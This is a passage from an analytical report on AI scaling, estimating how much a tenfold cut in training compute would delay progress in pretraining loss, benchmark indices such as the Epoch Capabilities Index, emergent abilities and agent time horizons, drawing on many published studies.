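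Developers have since used far more compute than that. Meta trained Llama 3 with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 44 times as much. The failure that Kaplan and colleagues foresaw came from their rule, and Hoffmann and colleagues removed the contradiction by increasing text as fast as model size. An actual shortage of text could bring the failure back. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that changes in training data or method can also move a model onto a different curve. Some developers would probably make such changes during a cut.

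A second possibility is that the exponent is right but the estimate of the floor is wrong. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the formula from Kaplan and colleagues gives a loss of 1.32 nats, which is below both estimates of the floor in the Chinchilla formula, though the comparison is rough because the two teams used different text and tokens. To anyone who expected 1.32, a normal training run would seem to fall short. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) shows the same mistake in Pythia, a family of openly published models. A power law without a floor, fitted to the smaller models, predicted a loss 0.50 nats too low for the 12-billion-parameter model. Adding a floor cut the average error on the larger models from 22 percent to 6 percent.

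Sometimes loss departs from its expected path because of a fault in the training run. Marin recounts that it trained a 32-billion-parameter model mostly with a recipe that had worked at 8 billion, and the loss became unstable between about 70,000 and 80,000 training steps. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that the run returned to its expected path after the engineers fixed the instability and a separate fault in how they shuffled the data. The smooth curves in published papers come from runs in which someone has already dealt with such problems, as *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) explains.

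Choosing the wrong model size is a milder fault of the same kind. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that a common method of choosing it is biased. For Llama 3, the bias would waste 6.5 percent of the training compute, equivalent to about nine days of progress.

Loss might fall exactly as predicted while users find the new model disappointing, a common complaint about OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The formula for converting compute to loss would still work, but a separate assumption about how loss relates to usefulness would have failed.

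### Was there a wall?

Claims that scaling had hit a wall date mainly from late 2024. Kaplan and Hoffmann had fitted their scaling laws to loss, and "performance" can mean much more than loss. OODA Loop's *A new AI scaling law shell game?*, an essay from November 2024, argued that scaling laws were supposed to predict performance mathematically from data, parameters and compute, and that they were failing as laws. OpenAI's GPT-4 report had forecast only loss and the results of one coding test, and it said that some capabilities remained hard to predict.

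The claim that scaling has hit a wall has not held up well for pretraining loss. Marin made both of its successful loss forecasts in 2026, at 10²³ FLOP. That is still far below the compute of the largest training runs. Companies rarely publish the losses from those runs, so the scaling exponent could have changed at the frontier without outsiders knowing.

Magic's results show how hard it can be to tell whether progress from scaling has stalled. Each tenfold increase in compute between 10²¹ and 10²³ FLOP lowered its loss on mathematical reasoning by 0.12 bits per byte, but the next one lowered it by only 0.06. Under a power law with a floor, the improvements should shrink by the same ratio at every step, but here the first two are almost equal and the third is half as large. The cause could be a change in the exponent, a less well-tuned run or noise, and four points are too few to determine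 which.

The complaint makes more sense if it is about usefulness. It then casts doubt on how well loss measures usefulness, but little on whether more compute lowers loss.

### Why loss is smooth and uninformative

Loss changes smoothly because it is an average over a huge number of token predictions. It falls when a model raises the probability of the right token from 1 percent to 2 percent, even if the model would still have written the wrong one. Training also reduces loss directly, while it affects test scores only indirectly. OpenAI chose loss for its main GPT-4 forecast because it tends to be less noisy than other measures.

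The same averaging hides most of the capabilities people care about. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on following a long argument, and a better model raises the typical probability of predicting those tokens correctly from 1 percent to 50 percent. Its loss on them falls by 3.9 nats, but its average loss falls by only 0.004 nats, or about 0.2 percent. That is as small as Marin's forecasting error and about an eighth of the increase in loss from a tenfold compute cut at 10²⁶ FLOP. Better prediction of punctuation could lower the average by just as much.

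Averages can also combine kinds of text on which models improve at different rates. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) therefore proposes fitting the ratio of the errors on two kinds of text, to show whether the gap between them narrows or widens as compute grows.

Below about 10²¹ FLOP, Marin's small models scored close to chance on harder benchmarks, even as the probabilities they gave to correct answers rose steadily. Measuring loss would have shown progress that no user could have noticed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on some tasks starts to improve only after loss falls below a certain threshold. The 0.03 to 0.04 nat increase in loss from a tenfold compute cut at 10²⁶ FLOP could therefore make no difference to one task but determine whether a model can do another at all.

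## Do benchmark scores follow compute?

Benchmarks test whether a model can answer exam questions, solve mathematics problems or fix software, so they measure the abilities people care about more directly than pretraining loss does. A single benchmark is a poor guide to how much time a compute cut would lose, because the same cut can lower the score by one point or by 40. An index that combines about 40 benchmarks works better. A tenfold cut in compute lowers that index by roughly nine points, or about eight months of progress at the recent pace, provided that extra compute helps today's models about as much as it helped the models of 2023 and 2024.

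### Why one benchmark is not enough

A benchmark's score usually follows an S-curve as models improve. As Epoch AI explains, a bad model and a terrible one both score zero, and a good model and an excellent one both score 100 percent, so a benchmark can only separate the models in between. The usual formula for the curve is the sigmoid function

score = σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

where x rises steadily with the logarithm of effective compute. Suppose that on some benchmark a tenfold cut lowers x by 2.

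| Score before the cut | Score after the cut | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 99.8% | 98.2% | 1.6 |
| 98.2% | 88.1% | 10.1 |
| 73.1% | 26.9% | 46.2 |
| 26.9% | 4.7% | 22.2 |
| 1.8% | 0.2% | 1.6 |

If effective compute grows by 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, the delay is ten months in every row. Judged only by points lost, the cut could look trivial or devastating, depending on the benchmark.

The curve also determines how precisely a score can measure time. When models score around 50 percent on this benchmark, normal progress adds points at a rate of 59 a year, so a one-point error in the score shifts the time estimate by six days. At 98 percent, the same error shifts it by about three months. The best models would take 22 months to go from 10 to 90 percent, and outside that period the benchmark would measure time poorly. Real benchmarks are usually worse, because guessing can earn 25 percent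 on a four-choice test and mistakes in the answer key can keep a perfect model below 100.

### Can compute predict a score?

In 2024, David Owen made an early attempt to test whether benchmark scores follow compute, by fitting straight lines and S-curves to the scores of public models from many developers. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) report that he found scores moderately predictable. They also credit him with pointing out that forecasting is hardest before models reach the steep part of the curve.

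Developers differ in how much ability they get from the same compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models that one developer trained in much the same way at different sizes. A single statistical factor explained nearly 80 percent of the variation in scores. Within a family, this factor rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, which explained more than 90 percent of the factor's variation (R² above 0.9). Across families, raw compute was a poor predictor.

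Ruan and colleagues expressed each model's ability as the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it. This is effective compute, measured with benchmarks instead of loss. They fitted S-curves to 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10²² FLOP and predicted the scores of 30 larger models on four tasks. Their errors were much smaller than with raw FLOP. They registered the curves in May 2024, and the predictions also held for models released over the next few months, including Llama 3.1 405B.

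*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18, or 39 percent. On the other 28, scores fell as models got better at predicting text, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated or showed no trend. Small changes in setup also affected the results. A test of common-sense questions scaled cleanly in one study and erratically in another that used fewer answer choices, and measuring loss on computer code instead of web text could reverse which training data looked better.

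The 39 percent figure comes from Lourie and colleagues' test of whether pretraining loss predicts scores, which is not a direct test of compute. They looked for a close fit to a straight line after a simple transformation, and counted a sudden S-shaped rise as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate. A steep S-curve doesn't prevent converting compute into time, but tasks on which better models score worse do cause a problem, because the conversion assumes that capability never falls as effective compute rises.

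A team at Apple got more regular results by training all the models itself. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. With the ratio of text to parameters held fixed, accuracy Q on each of 12 benchmarks followed

−log Q = A / C^α,

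where C is training compute and A and α depend on the benchmark. They fitted the curves to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the worst was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems. Predicting accuracy directly from compute worked better than going through an intermediate measure such as loss, because the errors of the two steps add up. But Krajewski and colleagues left out scores within five points of random guessing when they fitted the curves, so their result doesn't help with tasks that models can barely do.

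Work from 2026 still includes that condition. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a two-parameter law that fits a task's accuracy as a function of training compute once that accuracy is above chance. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) still cites the 39 percent result and concludes that carefully chosen metrics remove some but not all of the irregularity. It also cites evidence that loss and capability correspond closely as long as the pretraining data stay the same.

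So compute predicts scores fairly well for one developer with one training recipe, on tasks its models can already partly do. A developer is in nearly that situation right after a cut, with the same methods and data as before but a tenth of the chips.

### The best score at each level of compute

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated what the best available training recipe achieves with a given amount of compute. Using about 7,000 models and six benchmarks, they estimated the score that only 2 percent of models exceed at each level of pretraining compute. This score followed an S-curve in the logarithm of compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, it was 54 percent on hard competition mathematics and 42 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions.

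Models that had only been pretrained often scored lower than others trained with less compute, but the best scores after the later stages of training rose much more consistently with compute.

Zhang and colleagues then fitted the boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. The boundary hardly moved on four of the six benchmarks, but it kept rising on mathematics, so newer models did better with the same compute. A tenfold compute cut delays progress on a task by 17 months if only compute raises the best score, and by much less if methods are also improving quickly.

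However, the stability is weak evidence for the longer figure, because the later periods were only three months long. If algorithms improve 3x a year, three months of progress is equivalent to having 1.3 times as much compute, a difference the test could easily have missed.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

To follow progress for longer than one benchmark lasts, Ho, Denain and colleagues combined 38 of them. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

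score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)).

- C_m is the model's capability.
- D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals it scores 50 percent.
- α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise from near zero to near 100 percent.

Scores from models tested on more than one benchmark link the benchmarks' scales. Suppose a model scores 73 percent on an old benchmark and 27 percent on a new one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 2. The model's capability is 0.5 units above the old benchmark's difficulty and 0.5 units below the new one's, so the new benchmark is one unit harder. A weak model tested only on the old benchmark and a strong model tested only on the new one can then be placed on the same scale.

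Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from 1,324 scores of 179 models. The data don't determine the scale's zero or unit size, so the researchers gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of zero and a slope of one. GPT-4's estimated capability was 1.60, GPT-4.5's was 2.09 and GPT-5's was 2.65. The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The formula doesn't include dates or compute, so it doesn't force capability to rise steadily with either.

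Capability on this scale also predicts a quite different measure, the logarithm of a model's time horizon (the length of task it can complete), with an R² of 0.85. The median R² for single benchmarks is 0.62.

Reducing a model's capability to one number hides some differences. Anthropic's Claude models do better than their estimated capability predicts on a software engineering benchmark and worse on one about locating photographs. Developers might also train for the benchmarks they advertise. To check this, Ho, Denain and colleagues compared benchmarks that leading developers report with benchmarks they don't. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is equivalent to less than three months of progress. The gap could easily have come from chance.

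Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which now draws on 41 benchmarks. It uses a different scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models are 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 ECI points.

### What a tenfold cut costs on the index

To relate capability to compute, Ho, Denain and colleagues used

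C_m = k · ln F_m + b,

where F_m is training compute in FLOP, k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k within families of models that share a recipe, so that better algorithms could not pass for the effect of compute. Only three families had enough data, all of them from Meta: k was 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, with an average of 0.168.

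The cost of a tenfold cut follows in two steps:

1. Capability falls by k · ln 10 = 0.168 × 2.303 = 0.39 units, or about nine ECI points.
2. At 0.55 units a year, the best models take 0.39/0.55 = 0.70 years to gain that much, which is a little over eight months.

The delay is six months with the lowest k and ten months with the highest. Varying only the growth rate across its confidence interval gives a delay of seven to ten months.

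In the same data, b rose by 0.297 units a year among the most capable models, so a year of algorithmic progress was equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x. The rest of the 0.55 units corresponds to growth in training compute of 4.5x a year, which matches the historical rate. But the 6x estimate is very uncertain. Estimates from the three families range from 1x to 50x, and looking directly for later models that match earlier ones with less compute gives estimates from 2x to 400x.

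The delay estimate is steadier than that because it divides the capability a cut removes by the capability a normal year adds, which doesn't require separating algorithms from compute. It also avoids the mix of reference algorithms that can make the ten-month figure too low.

Scale-dependent algorithms could still cause an error, because the formula assumes that k is the same for every generation of models. If better algorithms have raised k, a cut now lowers scores by more than nine points. Ho, Denain and colleagues raise this possibility but did not have enough data to test it. The newest model family in their data has the lowest k, which suggests that k has not risen, though they are suspicious of that estimate.

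More recent scores from Epoch AI show how much the gain from extra compute varies between models. Llama 2 7B and 70B were trained on the same amount of text, so they differ tenfold in compute, and they are 15 ECI points apart. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B differ almost ninefold and are ten points apart. Going from 70B to 405B took 5.8 times as much compute and added only 3.5 points. Nine points for a factor of ten is therefore a rough average, and a tenfold cut may lower scores by less for the strongest models. The scores are also uncertain, with a 90 percent interval for Llama 2 7B alone that covers 16 points.

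### Did reasoning models change the exchange rate?

Eight months is an average over a period in which the pace changed. The best fit with a single break to the data from Ho, Denain and colleagues puts the break in April 2024, with capability growing by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. But the method is prone to false alarms, and found an acceleration 38 percent of the time in artificial data that had none.

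Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested the change more carefully, using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well they predicted later models' results.

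Three of the four measures had accelerated. Two separate straight lines fitted the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Some steadily accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so the current rate of progress is uncertain.

WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Developers have not focused on that setting, but WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch AI warns that the three measures that did accelerate are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check automatically. Progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

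A later Epoch AI analysis puts the ECI trend at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. If a tenfold cut costs nine points throughout, the exchange rate looks like this:

| Trend | Growth per year | Delay from a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, before April 2024 | 0.352 units | 13 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, after April 2024 | 0.689 units | 7 months |
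| Epoch AI, non-reasoning models | 6 points | 18 months |
| Epoch AI, reasoning models | 14 points | 8 months |

On these numbers, reasoning models have roughly halved the delay from a compute cut, but the nine-point figure comes only from families of non-reasoning models. If reasoning models improved faster because each tenfold increase in compute now adds 21 points instead of nine, a tenfold cut would also lower scores by 21 points, and the delay would still be 18 months. If they improved faster because developers found better methods, or were quickly increasing a kind of compute they had barely used before, the delay has fallen to about eight months. Benchmark trends don't show why scores rose faster, so they cannot distinguish these cases.

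Separately, a one-time jump can shorten the delay from a compute cut. DeepSeek's V3 has an ECI of 133, and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3 and released less than a month later, has 140. At nine points per factor of ten, that gain is equivalent to about a fivefold increase in compute. If compute were cut tenfold just before such a jump, and the new method still worked at the smaller scale and arrived on time, it would make up almost seven of the nine missing points at once. An ability that was due just before the jump would then arrive only about two months late. Such discoveries are hard to predict, so the delay from any particular cut is too.

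### Does an index point mean anything?

Benchmark scores may rank models without measuring how far apart they are. The Mohs scale has this limitation. It ranks minerals by which one scratches which, with diamond at 10, corundum at 9 and topaz at 8, but the gap in hardness between diamond and corundum is much larger than the gap between corundum and topaz. If benchmarks are similar, saying that progress doubled from 7 points a year to 14 means little.

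The ECI does produce intervals, but they come from the choice of a sigmoid curve. Under that curve, going from 50 to 73 percent on a benchmark takes as much extra capability as going from 73 to 88. Another curve would give different intervals. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried straight lines cut off at 0 and 100 percent, and these predicted scores about as well as the sigmoid did.

The choice of benchmarks can also widen the gaps between models' scores. More than half of the benchmarks in the paper came out in April 2024 or later, and many of them test programming, mathematics or tool use. If newer benchmarks separate reasoning models especially well, they could account for part of the acceleration.

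Measuring delay requires only a ranking of models. Suppose GPT-5, released in August 2025, had scored nine points lower because of a tenfold cut in compute. Its score of 141 would have put it between o1-mini (September 2024) and o1 (December 2024). The best models had therefore passed that level by December 2024, about eight months before GPT-5. Squaring every score on the index, or stretching its upper half to twice the length, would still leave the weakened GPT-5 between the same two models.

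The reply is incomplete because the nine points came from Llama models much lower on the scale. Applying them to GPT-5 assumes that a point means the same at both levels. To avoid relying on units, one has to compare two real models that differ only in compute and find when the best models first matched each one.

Llama 3.1's 70B and 405B models allow such a comparison. On Epoch AI's current scores, the first model to match the 70B model was GPT-4, in March 2023, and the first to match the 405B model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June 2024. So a 5.8-fold difference in compute was worth 15 months, about twice what the standard formula predicts. But the best score hardly rose in the year after GPT-4, so if the 70B model had scored just one point higher, the first model to match it would have been Claude 3 Opus, in February 2024, and the gap would have been less than four months.

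## Do abilities appear suddenly as compute grows?

On some tests, models score no better than chance across a wide range of training compute and then improve quickly. Many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Other tasks seem to have a real threshold, and luck can help decide which training runs cross it. A tenfold compute cut still delays such abilities by the usual 10 to 14 months on average, but where luck is involved, the delay could be zero or close to two years.

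### The original claim

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Extrapolating from smaller models would not predict such an ability, because their scores show no trend. One of the paper's many examples is a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, until the 13-billion-parameter version, trained with 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, did much better. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at about 10²³ FLOP.

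In another test, Word in Context, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing, even at about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3's developers suspected the model's design or training objective was the cause. But Google's PaLM, which had neither of the changes they suggested, beat chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A version of PaLM trained with roughly a tenth of that compute did far worse, so in this case a tenfold cut would have removed most or all of the ability.

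The amount of compute at which an ability appears can vary. Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower it, and GPT-3 learned arithmetic with about a quarter of the compute LaMDA needed. At a growth rate of 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, that difference equals about six months of growth. The difference alone doesn't undermine the conversion from compute to time, because effective compute is supposed to account for differences in data and methods.

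### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability p, which rises smoothly with scale, and an answer counts only if all L of its tokens are right. If errors are independent, then

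accuracy ≈ p^L.

The same formula applies to a task with many steps. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes a 50-step task 0.5 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step it succeeds 8 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, 61 percent. An improvement of nine percentage points per step might therefore look like a sudden new ability to someone who saw only the final results.

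Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's answers to multiplication and addition problems. When they counted the wrong tokens instead of requiring a perfect answer, the same answers showed smooth improvement with scale. When they generated more test problems, which made very low scores measurable, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that had supplied many of the original examples, they found that over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules. They also deliberately produced jumps in image-processing networks by choosing harsh scoring rules.

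What would a tenfold cut do to a skill like this? Suppose it doubles the chance of failing each step.

| Success per step, before and after the cut | Average failed steps out of 50 | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% → 80% | 5 → 10 | 0.5% → 0.001% |
| 95% → 90% | 2.5 → 5 | 8% → 0.5% |
| 99% → 98% | 0.5 → 1 | 61% → 36% |
| 99.9% → 99.8% | 0.05 → 0.1 | 95% → 90% |

In every row, the delay is the same and the number of failed steps doubles, but the loss of complete successes ranges from about half a percentage point to 25 points. Making the task longer has a similar effect to making the model worse. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a 100-step task 37 percent of the time, about as often as a model with 98 percent accuracy per step completes a 50-step task.

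Real models only roughly follow this formula. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent, and *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that accuracy per step changes over a long task and that models may correct their own mistakes. The paper uses the simple formula to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. Under the formula, raising accuracy from 99 to 99.5 percent per step doubles the number of steps a model has an even chance of completing, from 69 to 138.

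### Does it matter if scoring causes the jump?

Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that all-or-nothing scoring often measures what users want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but it is still wrong, and any partial credit for it would be arbitrary.

Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares gaining an ability to learning to jump a one-meter hurdle. The height an athlete can jump rises gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply as that height nears one meter. Many reasoning tasks are similar because one wrong step can ruin everything after it. Before a model can do such a task, researchers may not know which simpler skills to measure. They might predict a model's loss exactly without knowing which tasks it could do that a model with a tenth of the compute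 could not.

A jump in ability is easier to explain if the underlying skill improves smoothly, but it is no less important. When a program has to run or a proof has to be valid, the last column of the table is what matters, and the same may be true of some dangerous abilities. Partial success is worth much more when a person can correct the errors. A model that fails one step in 50 on average could be very useful to an engineer who can find and fix the failed step, and for that engineer a tenfold cut in compute would reduce the model's usefulness gradually.

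### Thresholds in pretraining loss

Scoring doesn't explain every jump. Wei gives the example of converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, where even the loss on the correct answer falls abruptly at a certain scale.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* has more systematic evidence. A team from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mix of English and Chinese text. On eight of their 12 tests, scores improved from the start as pretraining loss fell. The other four tests were multiple-choice exams in English (MMLU) and Chinese (C-Eval), and school mathematics problems (GSM8K) in both languages. On these, models scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. Models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters all followed the same curve of score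 against loss, so the threshold depended on loss, not size.

The team then rescored the two exams with gradual measures. The probability that models gave to the right answer also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score, which measures the squared error of a model's probabilities, improved earlier, but before the threshold it got no better than 0.75, the score for giving all four options equal probability. The models had become less confident in their wrong answers without learning to pick the right one. A similar effect could explain why jumps in LaMDA's multiple-choice results disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score.

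The figure of 2.2 doesn't apply to models that use different training text or tokens. The sample is also small, with only four tests of two kinds. The team warns that larger models may not have any new thresholds to cross.

If an ability appears only once loss falls below a threshold, a tenfold compute cut delays the whole ability by the usual ten to 14 months, but its arrival date may be very hard to forecast. At 10²⁶ FLOP, a tenfold change in compute moves loss by only 0.03 to 0.04 nats, so an error that large in the estimated threshold would shift the forecast by most of a year. But the error would shift the forecasts with and without the cut about equally, so the estimated delay would hardly change.

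### Training runs that differ only by chance

If abilities appeared at a threshold in loss, every training run that reached the same loss would produce a model with the same abilities. Testing this requires training the same model many times with different random seeds. A seed is a number that sets the model's starting parameters and, usually, the order of its training data.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with 200 copies at each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the copies split into a group that could do the longer sums and a group that mostly could not. The share scoring above 20 percent rose fairly smoothly with size, while the most common score jumped. So a researcher who trained one model of each size would probably have seen a sudden jump, even though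 the odds of success had changed gradually. No copy succeeded below a certain size.

Training a full language model 80 times would have been too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an existing model with half a billion parameters, and replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random values in 80 different ways. They then trained each copy on news text mixed with questions from MMLU:

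- When 5 percent of the text was exam questions, most copies scored near zero.
- At 10 percent, one group scored near zero and another scored 25 percent or more.
- Above 20 percent, all 80 copies scored around 25 percent or better.
- A version with 1.5 billion parameters reached that level in all 80 copies with only 10 percent exam questions.

Guessing earns 25 percent on this exam, so the groups differed mainly in whether a copy had learned to give a valid answer at all, which is a more basic ability than knowing the material.

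However, scoring did not cause the split, because loss on the exam questions also fell into distinct groups in the 10 percent case, a pattern very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.001). Loss on the training text formed a single smooth cluster, so two runs could have similar training loss but differ greatly on the exam.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when abilities appear during training, using ten runs at each of five sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, a model had to notice that a sequence of numbers was repeating and continue it. Some of the smallest models never learned to do this, while all ten runs succeeded at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but runs of the same size learned it at quite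 different points in training.

When performance jumped, several attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a model draws on, abruptly settled into a useful pattern. Baherwani and colleagues copied the new patterns from up to 16 heads into the version of the model saved just before the jump, and this alone produced most of the improvement.

These experiments are good evidence that luck matters in small models, but weak evidence about the largest ones. In both studies, larger models succeeded more reliably. *PolyPythias* (2025), which also compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, found training "largely stable" with some exceptions. But nobody trains a frontier model ten times to check, so an ability at the limit of what today's best models can do might still depend on luck, as repetition does in a model with 14 million parameters.

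Luck makes the delay itself random. Suppose a developer finishes a large training run every five months. Without a cut, the chance that each successive run has some new ability is 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 and then 100 percent. A tenfold cut that costs ten months moves each of these chances two runs later. If luck with the cut is independent of luck without it, the results are:

| | One developer | First of ten developers |
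|---|---|---|
| Average delay | 10 months | 10 months |
| Chance that the delay is exactly 10 months | 24% | 54% |
| Chance of no delay, or an earlier arrival | 18% | under 1% |
| Chance of a delay of 20 months or more | 18% | under 1% |

The second column covers only the first success among ten developers, who are assumed to be equally advanced and to train separate models. With so many attempts, one nearly always succeeds early, so the delay for the world is far more predictable than the delay for any one company. If a compute cut left fewer developers able to train large models, the world's delay would be longer and less predictable, because there would be fewer chances of an early success.

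Luck may also explain some cases where larger models seem to do worse, which would otherwise be a problem for converting compute into time. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found ranges of model size where average accuracy fell as models grew. Average accuracy among successful runs kept rising, so the overall average fell because a smaller share of runs succeeded.

### How far ahead can researchers see?

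Wei wrote that some abilities were unpredictable even from models with half the compute. Researchers have since done better than that.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave small models extra training on examples of the task. This fine-tuning makes the jump appear in weaker models, and more examples make it appear earlier still. They treated a test score as flat until loss falls to some value E, after which it rises in a straight line. They then fitted

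E(D) = k · (log D)^a + c,

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, a and c are constants. Extending this curve down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which a model should start to succeed without fine-tuning.

They fitted the curve to partly trained versions of OpenLLaMA 3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and checked the predictions against versions with 7 and 13 billion.

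| Test | How much more compute the method could see ahead | Equivalent time at 1.18 orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3x | 6 months |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9x | 6 months |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3x | 4 months |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9x | 3 months |

None of these reaches the factor of ten that a 90 percent cut removes. Snell and colleagues also used a generous test, counting a prediction as correct if it came within 0.1 nats of the true threshold, though many came much closer. In Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the Chinchilla formula, a prediction 0.1 nats too high at 5 × 10²² FLOP underestimates the compute needed by a factor of about seven. The comparison is rough because the two sets of models used different text. By contrast, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's coding results from models with a thousandth of its compute,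 but those models could already solve some of the problems.

The most impressive result so far is *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, November 2026), which made a test gradually easier until even small models could do some of it. It used three kinds of hint: showing the model the first part of a worked solution, showing the whole solution with some words hidden, and letting a stronger "teacher" model influence each word of the answer. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help and with compute, so the paper could fit one formula to both and use it to predict accuracy without help.

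They tried this on Delphi, the family that includes the 25-billion-parameter model whose loss Marin predicted. Without help, Delphi models trained with up to 10²² FLOP score close to zero on GSM8K, and the largest, trained with 10²³ FLOP, scores 25.9 percent. The formula predicted that score to within three percentage points, using a teacher and only models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models' scores without help gave a prediction 13 points too low. The formula therefore predicted across a thousandfold gap in compute, which corresponds to about two and a half years of progress.

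Part of the improvement came from averaging out luck by running several seeds at most compute levels. The forecasts were then off by 3.3 points on average, compared with 10.2 points using only the original runs, nearly all of which were single seeds. Developers would have to pay for the extra runs, but only at small scale.

The method is harder to use on abilities that no model has yet, because all three kinds of hint rely on worked solutions or a stronger teacher. For Delphi, the teacher was an existing Llama model that was given the solutions. Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried using a model from within each family as its teacher, again giving it the solutions, but the forecasts were poor. The two kinds of hint that need no teacher each missed Delphi's score by a wide margin when predicting more than tenfold ahead. One was too high and the other too low, although their average predicted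 the score well.

Other recent work makes narrower predictions. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) uses records of successful attempts at programming tasks to judge models that cannot yet complete such tasks themselves. Across ten pairs of models, this method ranked them in nearly the same order as their scores after further training. That helps a developer choose which model to train further, but it doesn't predict how much compute it will take for an ability to appear. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) addresses random variation between training runs, using an early sign inside the network to forecast when each run will develop induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Similar signs for more complex abilities would let developers see partway through training whether a run was going to succeed.

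## Does the length of tasks AI can complete follow compute?

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Comparisons between models that differ mainly in training compute suggest that cutting this compute tenfold shortens the horizon about 2.8-fold. At the average pace of 2019 to 2025, the best agents' horizons took 10.6 months to grow by that factor, and at the pace of late 2026 they take 5.4 months. The 5.4-month figure is less certain because it applies a measurement on models from 2024 to a trend that has since sped up.

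### How METR measures a time horizon

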